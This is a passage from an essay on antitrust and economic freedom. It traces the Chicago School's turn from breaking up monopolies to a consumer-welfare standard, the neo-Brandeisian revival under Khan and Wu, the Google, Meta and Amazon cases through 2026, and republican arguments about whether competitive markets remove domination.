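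That counts against Cowen's estimate, but it does little to support Anderson. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) studied Finland, which gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. Quit rates did not change, and job quality improved slightly at most. In interviews, people on both sides said representation mainly helped them share information. A minority on a board can be outvoted, so these studies have tested a weak form of worker voice. They show that it is cheap, but give little reason to think it frees workers from bad supervisors.

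Germany's works councils deal more directly with the everyday orders that Anderson describes. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer must hear the council before every dismissal, and needs its agreement, or an arbitration board's, on the timing of shifts and on any technology designed to monitor workers. About two in five private-sector employees have a council. The councils' effects are hard to measure because workers choose whether to set one up, and may do so when they are already in conflict with management.

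## The Chicago School: from breaking up monopolies to judging them by prices

Cowen replied to Anderson that competition between employers protects workers. Economists of the Chicago School similarly argue that competition between sellers protects customers, and American antitrust law has largely followed them since the 1970s. The school formed around the University of Chicago after the Second World War. Several of its leaders had earlier admired a colleague who wanted the government to break up the country's biggest corporations.

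### Simons and the enemy of democracy

Henry Simons published the pamphlet "A Positive Program for Laissez Faire" in 1934, when many Americans blamed competition for the Depression. It was reprinted in his *Economic Policy for a Free Society* (1948). Simons blamed the government, which he said had not properly kept industries competitive, controlled the money supply or used taxes to reduce inequality. He argued that competition should set prices and wages, but only if the government did all three.

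Simons called monopoly "in all its forms" the great enemy of democracy, including giant corporations, trade associations and trade unions. He thought that if a democracy left such groups alone, they would take over powers that belong to the state and might come to control it. If it regulated them, politicians would have to decide what every trade and occupation should earn. Because producers are organised and consumers are not, politicians would favour producers, as they had with tariffs. Simons expected the quarrels between organised groups to become so bitter that only a dictator could keep order.

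He also connected monopoly with personal freedom, arguing in an introduction about a decade later that people's right to their own labour is secure only where there are many possible buyers for it. A republican could make the same argument about a worker with only one possible employer.

Simons wanted every industry to be either competitive or publicly owned, and he proposed drastic changes in company law:

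- The federal government would take over the chartering of corporations and cancel every charter the states had granted.
- Congress would limit how much property any corporation could own, and the Federal Trade Commission would set limits for each industry so that no company could dominate it.
- Manufacturing and trading companies could not own shares in one another. Investment companies could own shares but not vote them.
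- The government would gradually take over the railroads, the utilities and any other industry where competition could not work.

Simons saw no reasonable excuse, outside the utilities, for a corporation worth 100 million dollars. He thought most giant firms owed their size to promoters' profits, personal ambition and monopoly, but even if size did save money, he would have given up the savings for more freedom and equality. He was less committed to public ownership. Van Horn reports in *Chicago's Shifting Attitude Toward Concentrations of Business Power (1934–1962)* that Simons privately called his proposal for it a "low, debating trick", made because he feared regulated private monopoly more.

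Simons used the same reasoning against unions. A union that raises wages above the competitive level reduces the number of jobs in its trade, and the workers it shuts out push wages down elsewhere. He thought skilled, well-paid workers gained most. The estimates of monopsony in the last section weaken this argument, because a firm that keeps wages low by hiring fewer people may hire more when a union sets the wage. Simons granted that unions could protect workers from arbitrary treatment if they gave up restrictive practices, but he had no plan for making them do so. By the mid-1940s he considered unions the hard monopoly problem and business monopoly a superficial one, though he still wanted to break up some corporate empires.

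### Director changes his mind

The pamphlet had sold nearly 24,000 copies by 1949. George Stigler praised it in a letter to the *New York Times* while he was a graduate student. Milton Friedman and Simons's closest friend, Aaron Director, also admired it. In 1947, at the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, Director spoke in the same session as Hayek and Eucken and called for limits on the size of corporations, shorter patents and stronger antitrust enforcement. Chicago and Freiburg differed little over big business at that point.

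Director was by then leading the Free Market Study, a research group at Chicago's law school that included Friedman and the lawyer Edward Levi. In November 1946 he had offered the group two views of American industry. Either its concentration was inefficient and kept people unequal, or most industry was competitive and put resources to their best use. According to Van Horn, members leaned towards the first view for several years. Friedman proposed making company directors own more of their firms' shares, partly because he hoped this would break up large corporations.

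Then Warren Nutter, a doctoral student whom Director and Friedman helped supervise, found that monopoly had not grown significantly in the United States since about 1900. In a 1950 book review, Director wrote that competition tended to destroy monopoly in all its forms. A year later he said that competition could control even large corporations. Nutter's finding was evidence against the belief of some socialists that monopoly was bound to spread, but it did not show that existing monopolies were harmless.

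Stigler and Friedman took longer to change their minds. Stigler was still calling for the breakup of giant companies in *Fortune* magazine in 1952. Ten years later, in *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman treated most of the economy as competitive. For the few industries where technical conditions make a single firm the cheapest arrangement, he compared the views of two earlier liberals. Simons preferred public ownership because he had seen regulation fail in the United States, and Eucken preferred regulation because he had seen public ownership fail in Germany. Friedman concluded that "private, unregulated monopoly" was the least evil, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why Not Abolish Antitrust?* quotes him, but only where such a monopoly was tolerable.

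By 1999 Friedman wanted no antitrust laws at all. In a speech the Cato Institute published, he said he had started out as a great supporter of them, but had watched the industries the laws were supposed to control take them over. Stigler had turned the same suspicion into a general theory of how industries capture their regulators.

### How much does monopoly cost?

Chicago economists also began to measure the harm. Suppose competing firms sell 1,000 kettles a month at 10 dollars each, which just covers their costs. One firm takes over the market and raises the price to 11 dollars. It would charge more if it weren't for the threat of new rivals. If sales fall by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price (an elasticity of demand of 1), they drop by about a tenth, to 900.

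Those who still buy kettles pay 900 dollars more in total, which goes to the seller. The other 100 kettles are no longer made, although people value them at between 10 and 11 dollars each, on average 50 cents more than they cost to make. Economists call this second loss the deadweight loss because nobody gains from it.

| Effect of a price 10% above the competitive level | Dollars | Share of competitive revenue |
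|---|---|---|
| Money that passes from buyers to the seller | 900 | 9% |
| Value of the lost output | 50 | 0.5% |

If the price rises by a fraction r and the elasticity is e, the deadweight loss is ½er² of competitive revenue and the transfer is r(1 − er). Because r is squared, modest overcharges cause little deadweight loss. With an elasticity of 1, a 20 per cent price rise causes a loss of 2 per cent of revenue and a transfer of 16 per cent.

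Arnold Harberger applied this reasoning to American manufacturing in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted 2009). He took profit rates for 73 industries from 1924 to 1928 and treated an above-average return on capital as a sign that prices were too high. He assumed an elasticity of demand of 1, which he thought was if anything too high, and counted up to a third of all manufacturing profits as monopoly profits. Even so, he wrote that he was amazed to find that monopoly's misuse of resources cost at most a thirteenth of 1 per cent of national income, or about $1.40 a person in the prices of the 1950s. He did not count the money that passed from buyers to sellers, a question he said he would leave to his "more metaphysically inclined colleagues".

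Stigler doubted Harberger's figure, though he remarked in 1956 that if it was right, economists would be more useful fighting fires or termites than monopoly. With a demand elasticity of only 1, a true monopolist would keep raising its price, since it would lose little revenue and save production costs. Real monopolists must therefore face more elastic demand, which makes the loss from monopoly larger.

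Harberger also assumed that monopolists produce as cheaply as competitive firms would. James Schmitz disputes this in the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*. In the industries he studied, productivity often doubled within a few years of a monopoly's collapse, and the monopolies had wasted inputs worth as much as 20 to 30 per cent of the industry's value added. These industry histories do not give a new total for the economy, but they show how much loss a method based on profits can leave out.

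Villard (1957), in *The Social Cost of Corporate Monopoly Profits*, did count the effect on incomes and still found the total cost insignificant. He noted that taxes took about half of corporate profits and that companies retained much of the rest, though retained profits also make shareholders richer. According to Wellford (2009), in *Introduction to Harberger's Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, Harberger's article helped make antitrust enforcement more cautious.

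### Price wars and the consumer

After the Free Market Study, Director and Levi also ran the Antitrust Project. Their young researchers studied the records of old antitrust cases to see whether the practices the courts had condemned made sense as ways of gaining a monopoly. *Aaron Director and the Origins of the Chicago School of Antitrust* (Kolasky, 2021) quotes the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who said Director's test was whether a practice raised or lowered output. Director published almost nothing on these questions, and his ideas spread mainly through his students.

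One of them, John McGee, studied predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin its rivals and then raises its price. In 1958 he argued that Standard Oil, which many people believed had won its monopoly this way, would have been foolish to try it. Giocoli (2022), in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, traces the topic from Director's early work to a central chapter of Robert Bork's best-known book.

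Suppose a refiner sells 90,000 barrels a month, its only rival sells 10,000, and each barrel costs them 10 dollars to produce. If the refiner cuts the price to 8 dollars, it loses 180,000 dollars a month to make its rival lose 20,000. The rival can close its plant and wait. If the rival goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy the plant cheaply and reopen it once the price goes up. The refiner would do better to buy the rival at the start, and McGee concluded from the trial record that Standard Oil had usually done so.

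Leslie (2012) argues that McGee misread the record and that courts have given too much weight to a theoretical article. McGee's theory also has gaps. A firm that ruins one rival may frighten many others, and a price war can make a rival's owners sell for less. Malcolm Burns found in 1986 that the American Tobacco Company's price wars had lowered the prices it paid for rivals. McGee showed that predation is expensive, but not that it is always unprofitable. In 1993 the Supreme Court nevertheless made predatory pricing cases very hard to win. A plaintiff now has to prove both that the price was below cost and that the predator was likely to recover its losses later.

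Bork, another of the project's researchers, set out the school's legal programme in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He claimed that Congress had passed the Sherman Act only to promote "consumer welfare", and the Supreme Court quoted him on this in 1979. His history was poor. William Letwin, who studied the act's origins for the same project, found that the public hated the trusts for corrupting legislators and driving out competitors as well as for raising prices. *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law* also connects antitrust with liberal political values from the beginning.

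Bork's phrase was also misleading because, as Kolasky notes, Bork meant total welfare, which counts a dollar as equally valuable whether the buyer or the seller has it. If the kettle makers had merged and this had cut their costs by 10 cents a kettle, they would have saved 90 dollars on 900 kettles. That is more than the 50 dollars of lost output, so Bork's version of the standard would favour the merger, even though buyers would be 950 dollars worse off. Under American merger guidelines since 1997, cost savings have counted as a defence only if they keep the merger from harming customers.

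Neither version measures the seller's power over anyone. The marketplace where the lamp maker sells charges at cost, so the transfer and the lost output are both zero, but it could still remove her at will. The kettle firm overcharges its buyers but has little power over them, because they can boil water in a pan.

The Harvard School also helped reshape the law. In *The Intellectual DNA of Modern U.S. Competition Law for Dominant Firm Conduct*, Kovacic describes the American rules on dominant firms as intertwined Chicago and Harvard ideas. By 1979, Richard Posner, a leading Chicago lawyer, thought the main remaining disagreement between the two schools was whether to break up the leading firms in concentrated industries.

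### Why did Chicago change?

New evidence partly explains Chicago's change of view, but not Director's, because he had changed his mind by 1951, before Harberger and McGee published. McGee recalled that he was sure there was a great deal of malevolent monopoly when he arrived at Chicago, but Director talked him out of it. Director's method also favored efficiency explanations. Peltzman says that when researchers could not explain a practice, they gave more weight to efficiency. No study had established this presumption about the purpose of unexplained practices.

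Van Horn emphasises politics in explaining the change. Socialists said that monopoly was inevitable, so people could choose only between private and public masters. Simons had answered that the state could break monopolies up. If competition destroyed monopolies anyway, liberals could answer the socialists while giving the state much less to do. This explanation fits Director's new position well, but Simons feared socialism as much in 1934 as Director did in 1950, so that fear alone cannot explain why the answer changed. Friedman's change may owe more to his disappointment with antitrust enforcement. Van Horn does not explain Stigler's change.

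Jacob Viner, who had taught Friedman and Director, kept to the older view. In a 1959 lecture honouring Simons, he said that if monopoly is common, the case for laissez faire requires the state to suppress or regulate it. *Jacob Viner's critique of Chicago neoliberalism* reports that he doubted rumours of a Chicago School fighting an "organized battle" against collectivism until he attended a conference there in 1951.

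The Volker Fund, a conservative foundation, paid for that conference. It had also paid for the Free Market Study, with money that Hayek raised, and it then supported the Antitrust Project. Levi found more donors for the project, including Sears Roebuck and Standard Oil of Indiana, one of the companies created when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Van Horn and the historian Philip Mirowski make this funding central to their account of the school. A hostile review of *Building Chicago Economics* (2013), which they edited with Thomas Stapleford, sums up their thesis as saying that the school "was bought", while admitting that they never say so. The review quotes a reply by the historian Bruce Caldwell, who called the argument "character assassination by innuendo" and found that the editors had dated one of Hayek's conversations at least 27 years too early.

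Van Horn (2009) notes in *How should the rise of the Chicago school be explained?* that Friedman also denied that business patronage mattered. In *The Chicago School, Hayek, and Neoliberalism* (2011), Caldwell first gives reasons to think that Hayek had almost no part in forming the school. For example, the economics department refused to hire him, and he disagreed with Friedman about money and method. But Hayek helped bring Director back to Chicago and find the money for both of Director's projects, so he mattered more to Chicago's antitrust work than to its economics.

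The Volker Fund was already financing the group while its members were still arguing much as Simons had, so the money probably did not simply determine their conclusions. It did give Director several years and a staff to develop and spread his ideas. Few scholars who still agreed with Simons had similar support.

### The case for the later view

Whatever the motives behind it, the later Chicago position starts with the claim that monopolies seldom last without the state's help. High prices attract new firms and lead customers to look for substitutes. Standard Oil refined about nine tenths of American oil around 1880 but less than two thirds by the time of its breakup. U.S. Steel made about two thirds of the country's steel when it was formed in 1901 and roughly half ten years later. Both declines support this claim, but they also show that erosion can take decades, a long time for someone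 who depends on the firm.

Large firms may also be large because they are better. Harold Demsetz tested this in 1973. He reasoned that if concentration lets firms collude to raise prices, small firms in concentrated industries should profit from the high prices too. He found that mainly the large firms earned more, which suggests that they had lower costs or better products. The test is not conclusive, because large firms might instead have forced their suppliers to accept lower prices, but it is a good reason not to treat size itself as evidence of wrongdoing.

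If both claims are right, wrongly attacking an efficient firm does more lasting damage than wrongly leaving a monopoly alone. A monopolist's high prices will eventually attract rivals, but competition does not overturn a bad precedent. American courts had set some bad precedents. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had only 7.5 per cent of local sales. A year later it ruled against three national companies for cutting the price of frozen pies in Salt Lake City, although the local firm that sued them was still profitable and the largest seller. As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Oliver (1986) told antitrust lawyers that the agency had often punished firms for "good, hard competitive pricing". The argument is much weaker where new firms cannot easily enter, because a monopoly wrongly left alone may then last as long as a bad precedent.

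Finally, a single goal makes enforcers easier to check. Officials who may pursue low prices, small business and the dispersal of power can justify almost any decision, since nearly every case serves one of these aims, and critics say this makes enforcement unpredictable. Under the consumer welfare standard, outsiders can at least ask for evidence that prices will rise or output will fall. Simons would have limited officials' discretion instead by having them enforce fixed limits on firm size. Such limits are also easy to check, and they restrict private power, but they would break up efficient firms as readily as wasteful ones. The later Chicago School rejected this tradeoff, which Simons had accepted in 1934.

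## The neo-Brandeisian revival of antitrust against power

Louis Brandeis thought that breaking up big companies would reduce efficiency less than most people believed. He was a Boston lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson on the trusts during the 1912 presidential election and joined the Supreme Court in 1916. He thought that a company became less efficient beyond a certain size because nobody could understand all of it, and that the trusts had grown mainly by buying some rivals and obstructing the rest.

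Brandeis also had an objection to giant corporations that did not depend on efficiency. In 1915 he told a federal commission that American workers had political liberty but lived under "industrial absolutism", because a giant corporation was too strong for them to bargain with. He defined industrial liberty as a share in running the business as well as in its profits. He valued independent shopkeepers for a similar reason. In 1933 the Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida law that taxed chain stores more heavily than independent shops. Brandeis dissented, writing that liberty depended on "participation by the many in the responsibilities and determinations of business".

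Brandeis accepted that shoppers might have to pay higher prices to protect small shops. In 1913 he defended manufacturers who fixed the retail prices of their goods, because price-cutting by department stores and chains was ruining those shops.

### What a low price can hide

The revival began with *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, an article Lina Khan published in 2017 while a law student. Khan asked how Amazon could threaten competition when it kept prices so low. Amazon took in $107 billion in 2015. It had rarely made much profit, but investors still valued its shares at more than 900 times earnings. Khan concluded that investors were rewarding growth. A company with such patient investors can afford to sell at a loss for years, a strategy McGee had thought irrational.

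In predatory pricing cases, American courts require proof that the accused firm is likely to recover its losses, and Khan thinks they look for the recovery in the wrong place. Suppose a retailer loses 100 million dollars to win the e-book market, by selling 50 million e-books at a loss of 2 dollars each. It then keeps e-book prices the same but charges publishers 50 cents more on each of the 200 million books of all kinds that it sells in a year. The retailer recovers the loss within a year, but a court that looked only at e-book prices would miss it.

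Her other main worry was that Amazon competes with businesses that depend on it. It can see which of its sellers' products do well and then offer its own versions. She suggested that the law could presume a dominant platform's below-cost prices are predatory and stop the platform from competing with its own users. Alternatively, the law could accept the monopoly and regulate it like a railroad, with a duty to serve everyone on fair terms.

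*The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, a reply from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, defends Amazon's low prices and its move into delivery as good for shoppers and sellers. The two sides disagree about Quidsi, an online diaper shop that Amazon bought in 2010 after heavily undercutting its prices. Parents clearly gained from the price war. Khan was concerned that other entrepreneurs would learn not to challenge Amazon, and diaper prices cannot show whether they did.

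Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, took the title of *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) from Brandeis. He wants regulators to block more mergers and resume breaking up dominant firms. He would replace the consumer welfare standard with a test that Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court in 1918, for whether a practice is part of competition or may "suppress or even destroy" it.

### Domination and character

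K. Sabeel Rahman, another legal scholar, focuses more on democratic control of the economy than on how competition works. In *Democracy Against Domination* (2017), he argues that free-market thinkers and expert regulators both leave ordinary people without control over the powers that govern them. The first treat the economy as a machine that needs no public choices, and the second leave those choices to specialists. He wants stronger antitrust and more public participation in economic regulation.

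Zephyr Teachout returns to Brandeis's idea that responsibility forms character. Her example is Lydgate, the doctor in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who borrows from Bulstrode, the only man in town with money to lend. When a man who threatens Bulstrode dies in suspicious circumstances, Lydgate does less about it than he could. Teachout thinks an economy with many owners gives more people the freedom to act on their consciences, and that they become better citizens by using that freedom.

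Bork had already dismissed this idea, saying there was no persuasive evidence that an independent shopkeeper makes a better citizen than a middle manager. Teachout replies that Bork should carry the burden of proof, because he was contradicting generations of observers. That answer is weak, because researchers can study the question. Goetz and Rupasingha (2006) found that American counties with more Walmart stores had less social capital, measured partly by voting and membership of associations. But Carden, Courtemanche and Meiners (2009) found no consistent link in surveys of individuals.

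Dispersed ownership also does little for people who don't own a business. An assistant in a small shop still works under a boss, and the main federal law against racial discrimination at work covers only employers with at least 15 staff.

### Two claims and their costs

Neo-Brandeisians often claim both that price tests miss economic harm that comes later or falls on someone other than the buyer, and that unaccountable power is wrong even if it never causes such harm. Khan's article mostly supports the first claim, but she also argues that antitrust exists to serve more interests than those of consumers. If a marketplace were certain never to raise its fees, worsen its service or slow innovation, the first claim would give no reason to act against it. The second still would, because the marketplace could remove a seller at any time.

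Many defenders of the consumer welfare standard can accept the first claim, since it requires only better measurement. The economist Carl Shapiro, who had worked in the Justice Department under Obama, wrote in "Antitrust in a Time of Populism" (2018) that merger control was too lax and that courts should watch dominant firms more closely. But he opposed using antitrust to reduce companies' political power and warned against punishing firms that grow by serving customers well.

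The same year, the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued that prices rise if the law protects small firms from larger rivals with lower costs, and he doubted that voters who shop for bargains would choose this. Basker (2005) studied several drugstore products and found that their average prices generally fell by 1.5 to 3 per cent soon after Walmart entered a city, and by about four times as much in the long run. By the long-run estimates, a household that spends 3,000 dollars a year on such goods would pay roughly 200 to 400 dollars more if a law had kept Walmart out.

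Hovenkamp's objection has less force where a dominant firm will eventually raise prices, because consumers then gain from early action. He has identified a cost of acting on the claim that power is wrong in itself, but he hasn't refuted the claim. People accept costs to protect other freedoms, and Brandeis and Simons were willing to accept them for freedom from concentrated private power. Neo-Brandeisians who agree with them still need to say how much they would ask shoppers to give up, and few have.

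### The movement in office

In October 2020 the Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee, including Khan, published a report of about 450 pages on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. They found that each company controlled access to some market and used that control to exclude rivals and dictate terms to other businesses. They asked Congress to bar the platforms from competing with the businesses that use them, and to declare that antitrust law protects workers, entrepreneurs and "democratic ideals" as well as consumers. In 2021 members introduced bills to restrict the platforms, but neither chamber passed the main ones.

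President Biden gave the movement more influence in the executive branch. In 2021 Wu joined the White House staff and Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That July Biden signed an executive order on competition with 72 initiatives for federal agencies. He described concentration as a threat to economic liberty and democratic accountability, but many of the initiatives had ordinary consumer aims, such as letting shops sell hearing aids without a prescription.

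In 1914 Congress gave the FTC the power to stop "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. A 2015 policy statement tied the phrase to consumer welfare, but the FTC withdrew it in July 2021, soon after Khan took over. In November 2022 the FTC went further and adopted a new policy. Officials would ask whether conduct was coercive, exploitative, abusive or something similar, and whether it tended to harm competitive conditions for consumers, workers or other businesses. Strong evidence on one question could make up for weaker evidence on the other, and officials would not always have to prove market power or actual harm. This was the closest the movement came to making the misuse of power an offence. Even so, a marketplace that could remove sellers at will but never did so would not have violated the policy. Critics also questioned how a firm could know in advance what words like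 "exploitative" and "abusive" forbid.

In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department lowered the concentration levels at which they presume a merger is illegal. They also told staff to consider a merger's effects on workers and suppliers and whether it would entrench a dominant firm. Shapiro complained that the draft no longer centered on market power. But the final version did not let officials block a merger merely because the merged company would be politically powerful.

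Courts could already protect sellers as well as buyers. In 2022 the Justice Department stopped the publisher Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster by showing that writers of likely bestsellers would receive smaller advances. It did not have to prove that readers would pay more for books, but its case still relied on an economic harm, lower pay for writers.

### What the second Trump administration kept and dropped

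Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded Khan in January 2025, told FTC staff in February to keep using the 2023 guidelines. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* for the third quarter of 2026 still treated them as current. His Commission also continued the big platform cases. But in May 2025 it dropped a suit accusing PepsiCo of giving Walmart better terms than smaller shops, a case Brandeis would probably have liked. Trump revoked Biden's competition order that August.

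Merger policy changed more. Biden's officials had disliked settlements, but their successors again approved mergers if the companies sold some assets. According to the Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), both agencies had become more willing by November to accept promises about conduct instead. The Mondaq *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* describes a more permissive climate for technology deals. It reports that a Texas court threw out an expanded merger notification form in February 2026, and that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division left abruptly. States made up for some of the reduced federal enforcement. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that state attorneys general took on Nexstar's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery.

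### Four cases against the platforms

The government filed the first Google and Meta cases in 2020, during Trump's first term and before any neo-Brandeisian ran an agency.

| Case | Filed | Decision on liability | Remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024: illegal monopoly | Conduct rules, no breakup | Both sides have appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: no current monopoly | None | The FTC has appealed |
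| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: illegal monopolies | Conduct rules, no breakup | Google plans to appeal |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | Trial due in March 2027 |

The Justice Department alleged that Google paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, so rivals could not win enough users to improve. Google paid more than 26 billion dollars for such deals in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used them to maintain its monopoly illegally. He found that it could raise the price of text advertisements without losing advertisers. He also cited an internal study suggesting that Google could make its search results considerably worse without losing revenue. The ruling rested on Google's market power and its exclusion of rivals, both familiar grounds in antitrust. It could not rest on the price charged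 to users, because they pay nothing to search.

Worries about consumers affected the remedy. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine, but Mehta refused both requests, partly because ending the payments could harm browser and phone companies and their customers. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors. These remedies took effect in February 2026. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), Google still did not have to hand over any data as of May because a technical committee had not settled the terms.

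Google argues on appeal that customers chose it "fair and square", and that AI companies such as OpenAI should not receive its data. The federal government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost reported in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the court will hear this appeal and the Meta appeal in January 2027.

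**Google advertising technology.** When someone opens a news site, software auctions the advertising space. Google owns both the main program publishers use to manage this space and AdX, a leading exchange that supplies bids. Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had illegally tied the two by requiring publishers who wanted AdX's live bids to use its program. Google had also stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. The direct victims were business customers who paid too much and lost some control over their own sales. Of the four cases, this one came closest to the movement's concern with dependence, but the decision still rested on monopoly and tying.

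The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains why Brinkema refused in September 2026 to make Google sell AdX. A breakup requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, and Google also owed its position to lawful investment and to acquisitions that regulators had cleared. She did not think distrust of Google was reason enough for a breakup. She ordered six years of conduct rules, with a monitor who can inspect Google's source code. Publishers may again set different minimum prices for different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that this change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent of ad spending to about 16.6, with publishers keeping the difference.

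The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory, although it had lost on the main remedy it wanted. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the parties were still working on the final judgment in mid-November. By Lovett's test, public rules and a monitor make Google's power over publishers less arbitrary, but Google keeps the exchange, and the rules expire. The causal test lets a company keep power it gained lawfully, however many businesses depend on it, so American law remains far from the neo-Brandeisian view.

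The FTC alleged that Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove threats to its monopoly. Since the services are free, the FTC said users had been harmed in ways other than price, including by seeing more advertisements. PYMNTS's *FTC v. Meta* criticises the FTC for defining the market without quantitative evidence. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because he found that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. By then, Americans spent only about 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends.

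The FTC lost because it could not prove present market power, whatever Meta's motives were when it bought the two companies. Boasberg's reasoning fits the way most people use these apps. But a parent whose child's school makes its announcements only in a Facebook group would find TikTok a poor substitute, and may depend on Meta even if the company has no monopoly over people's spare time.

The government has now failed three times to break up a big technology company, as Koenig (2026) notes in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

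The complaint that Khan's FTC and 17 states filed in 2023 differs sharply from her article in accusing Amazon of keeping prices too high. Suppose the lamp maker's marketplace charged her 12 dollars an order instead of 5, while an order through her own website cost her 4 dollars. To be left with 30 dollars a lamp, she would charge 42 dollars on the marketplace and 34 on her own site. The FTC alleges that Amazon hides the offers of sellers whose products are cheaper elsewhere. To avoid this, she would charge 42 dollars on both. A rival marketplace with lower fees could not attract buyers with lower prices either, so competition would not push the fee down.

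The FTC also alleges that Amazon pressed sellers to use its warehouses and delivery, and that a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie led other shops to raise their prices. In October 2026, Amazon asked the judge to dismiss both claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). A week earlier, the judge had refused to delay the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). Some sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued (Knox, 2026, *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*).

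In August 2026 Ferguson's FTC and 22 states brought another suit, alleging that Amazon had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, as Law360 reported in *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Both suits accuse Amazon of using its power to take more money from people, so neither would help the lamp maker against a marketplace that charged her only its costs.

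## Do competitive markets remove domination or hide it?

If antitrust law worked perfectly, the lamp maker would have several marketplaces to choose from. Republicans disagree about whether that would make her free. Some think no supplier has real power over a customer who can easily go elsewhere. Others think competition leaves much of the power in place and makes it harder to see. The disagreement is old. Taylor (2013) recalls in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that Adam Smith thought having many customers had freed tradesmen from the great landowners, while Rousseau despised commerce and called finance "a slave's word".

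### What a supplier can get away with

A supplier can worsen a customer's terms only until she would do better to leave, so its power over her is limited by her exit cost. Suppose her present phone contract is worth u euros a year to her after she has paid for it. The best alternative is worth v, and switching costs s. Her supplier can then take from her at most

u − v + s

If twenty companies offer the same contract, u equals v, so with a switching cost of €5 the limit is €5. If there is only one company, and her next best option would leave her €400 worse off in total, the limit is €400. Frank Lovett measures dependence the same way, and concluded in 2009 that a theoretically perfect market would contain no domination because leaving would cost nothing.

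Even when people can choose among many firms at the start, the firm they choose can gain the power to dominate them if leaving becomes harder later. A family might choose among twenty firms to store its photographs, but if the chosen firm refuses to hand them over twenty years later, the family cannot leave without losing them.

Competition between marketplaces would help the lamp maker a great deal. If a second marketplace reached the same buyers for the same fee, her exit cost would fall from 160,000 dollars to the 2,000 dollars needed to move her listings. She could criticise either marketplace in public without risking her business, unless the two shared a blacklist.

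### Competition as a kind of rule of law

In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus, a classical liberal, called Pettit's republicanism "profoundly antimarket". Pettit counts even undercutting a rival as interference. Gaus concluded that, on this view, anyone rich enough to ruin a competitor dominates him, so every successful business threatens freedom.

Pettit had written in 1997 that a seller who loses customers to a lower price can lower his own, so he is not permanently exposed to his rival. This works for two bakers who both charge €3 for a loaf that costs them €2 to make, but not for a baker whose loaves cost €2.40 to make when her rival sells at €2.20. A better answer is that the rival cannot take her customers unless they choose to go, and no single customer has much power over her. Gaus's charge is more convincing when a firm is rich enough to sell at a loss until its rivals close, but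 republicans can oppose that firm without opposing markets.

In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit argued that trade does not in itself involve domination. An ordinary offer adds an option and leaves a person's others unchanged, whereas a threat makes one of them worse. He held that unequal property limits what people can do, much as their natural circumstances do, and becomes a problem for republicans when it lets some people interfere with others at will. He thought nobody in a well-functioning labour market would be at the mercy of a particular master, though he recommended no more than "complacency" about markets. In Mantzavinos's dialogue between Pettit and a student, the student sees non-domination in markets as an important gap in republican thought.

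Taylor wants republicans to celebrate competitive markets, for the same reason that they value the rule of law. In a perfectly competitive market, with many buyers and sellers, full information and free exit, a firm cannot worsen terms at will, because it has to accept the market price. Nor can it do so with impunity, because its customers or workers would leave. Neither of the conditions in Pettit's definition of domination is met. Taylor then compares such a market with Pettit's three requirements for a constitution that nobody can manipulate:

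- **Laws should be general and public.** A competitive price is the same for everyone, and everyone can find out what it is.
- **Power should be dispersed.** No buyer or seller is large enough to affect the price.
- **Majorities should not be able to change the law too easily.** No group of buyers or sellers, however large, can impose its will on the rest.

Taylor admits the comparison is imperfect, because prices change constantly and do not result from public discussion. He replies that citizens may sensibly use a mechanism nobody controls, such as a lottery for school places, if they have approved it and keep supervising it. But a school lottery gives each child the same chance, while a market gives more to people who start with more. Taylor's case therefore depends on the redistribution he recommends alongside competition.

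Deutscher makes a related argument in *Competition Law and Democracy* (2024), whose subtitle calls markets "institutions of antipower". He argues that competition law is the right remedy for concentrated economic power because a competitive market denies any firm the power to interfere with others at will.

### When is a high price an interference?

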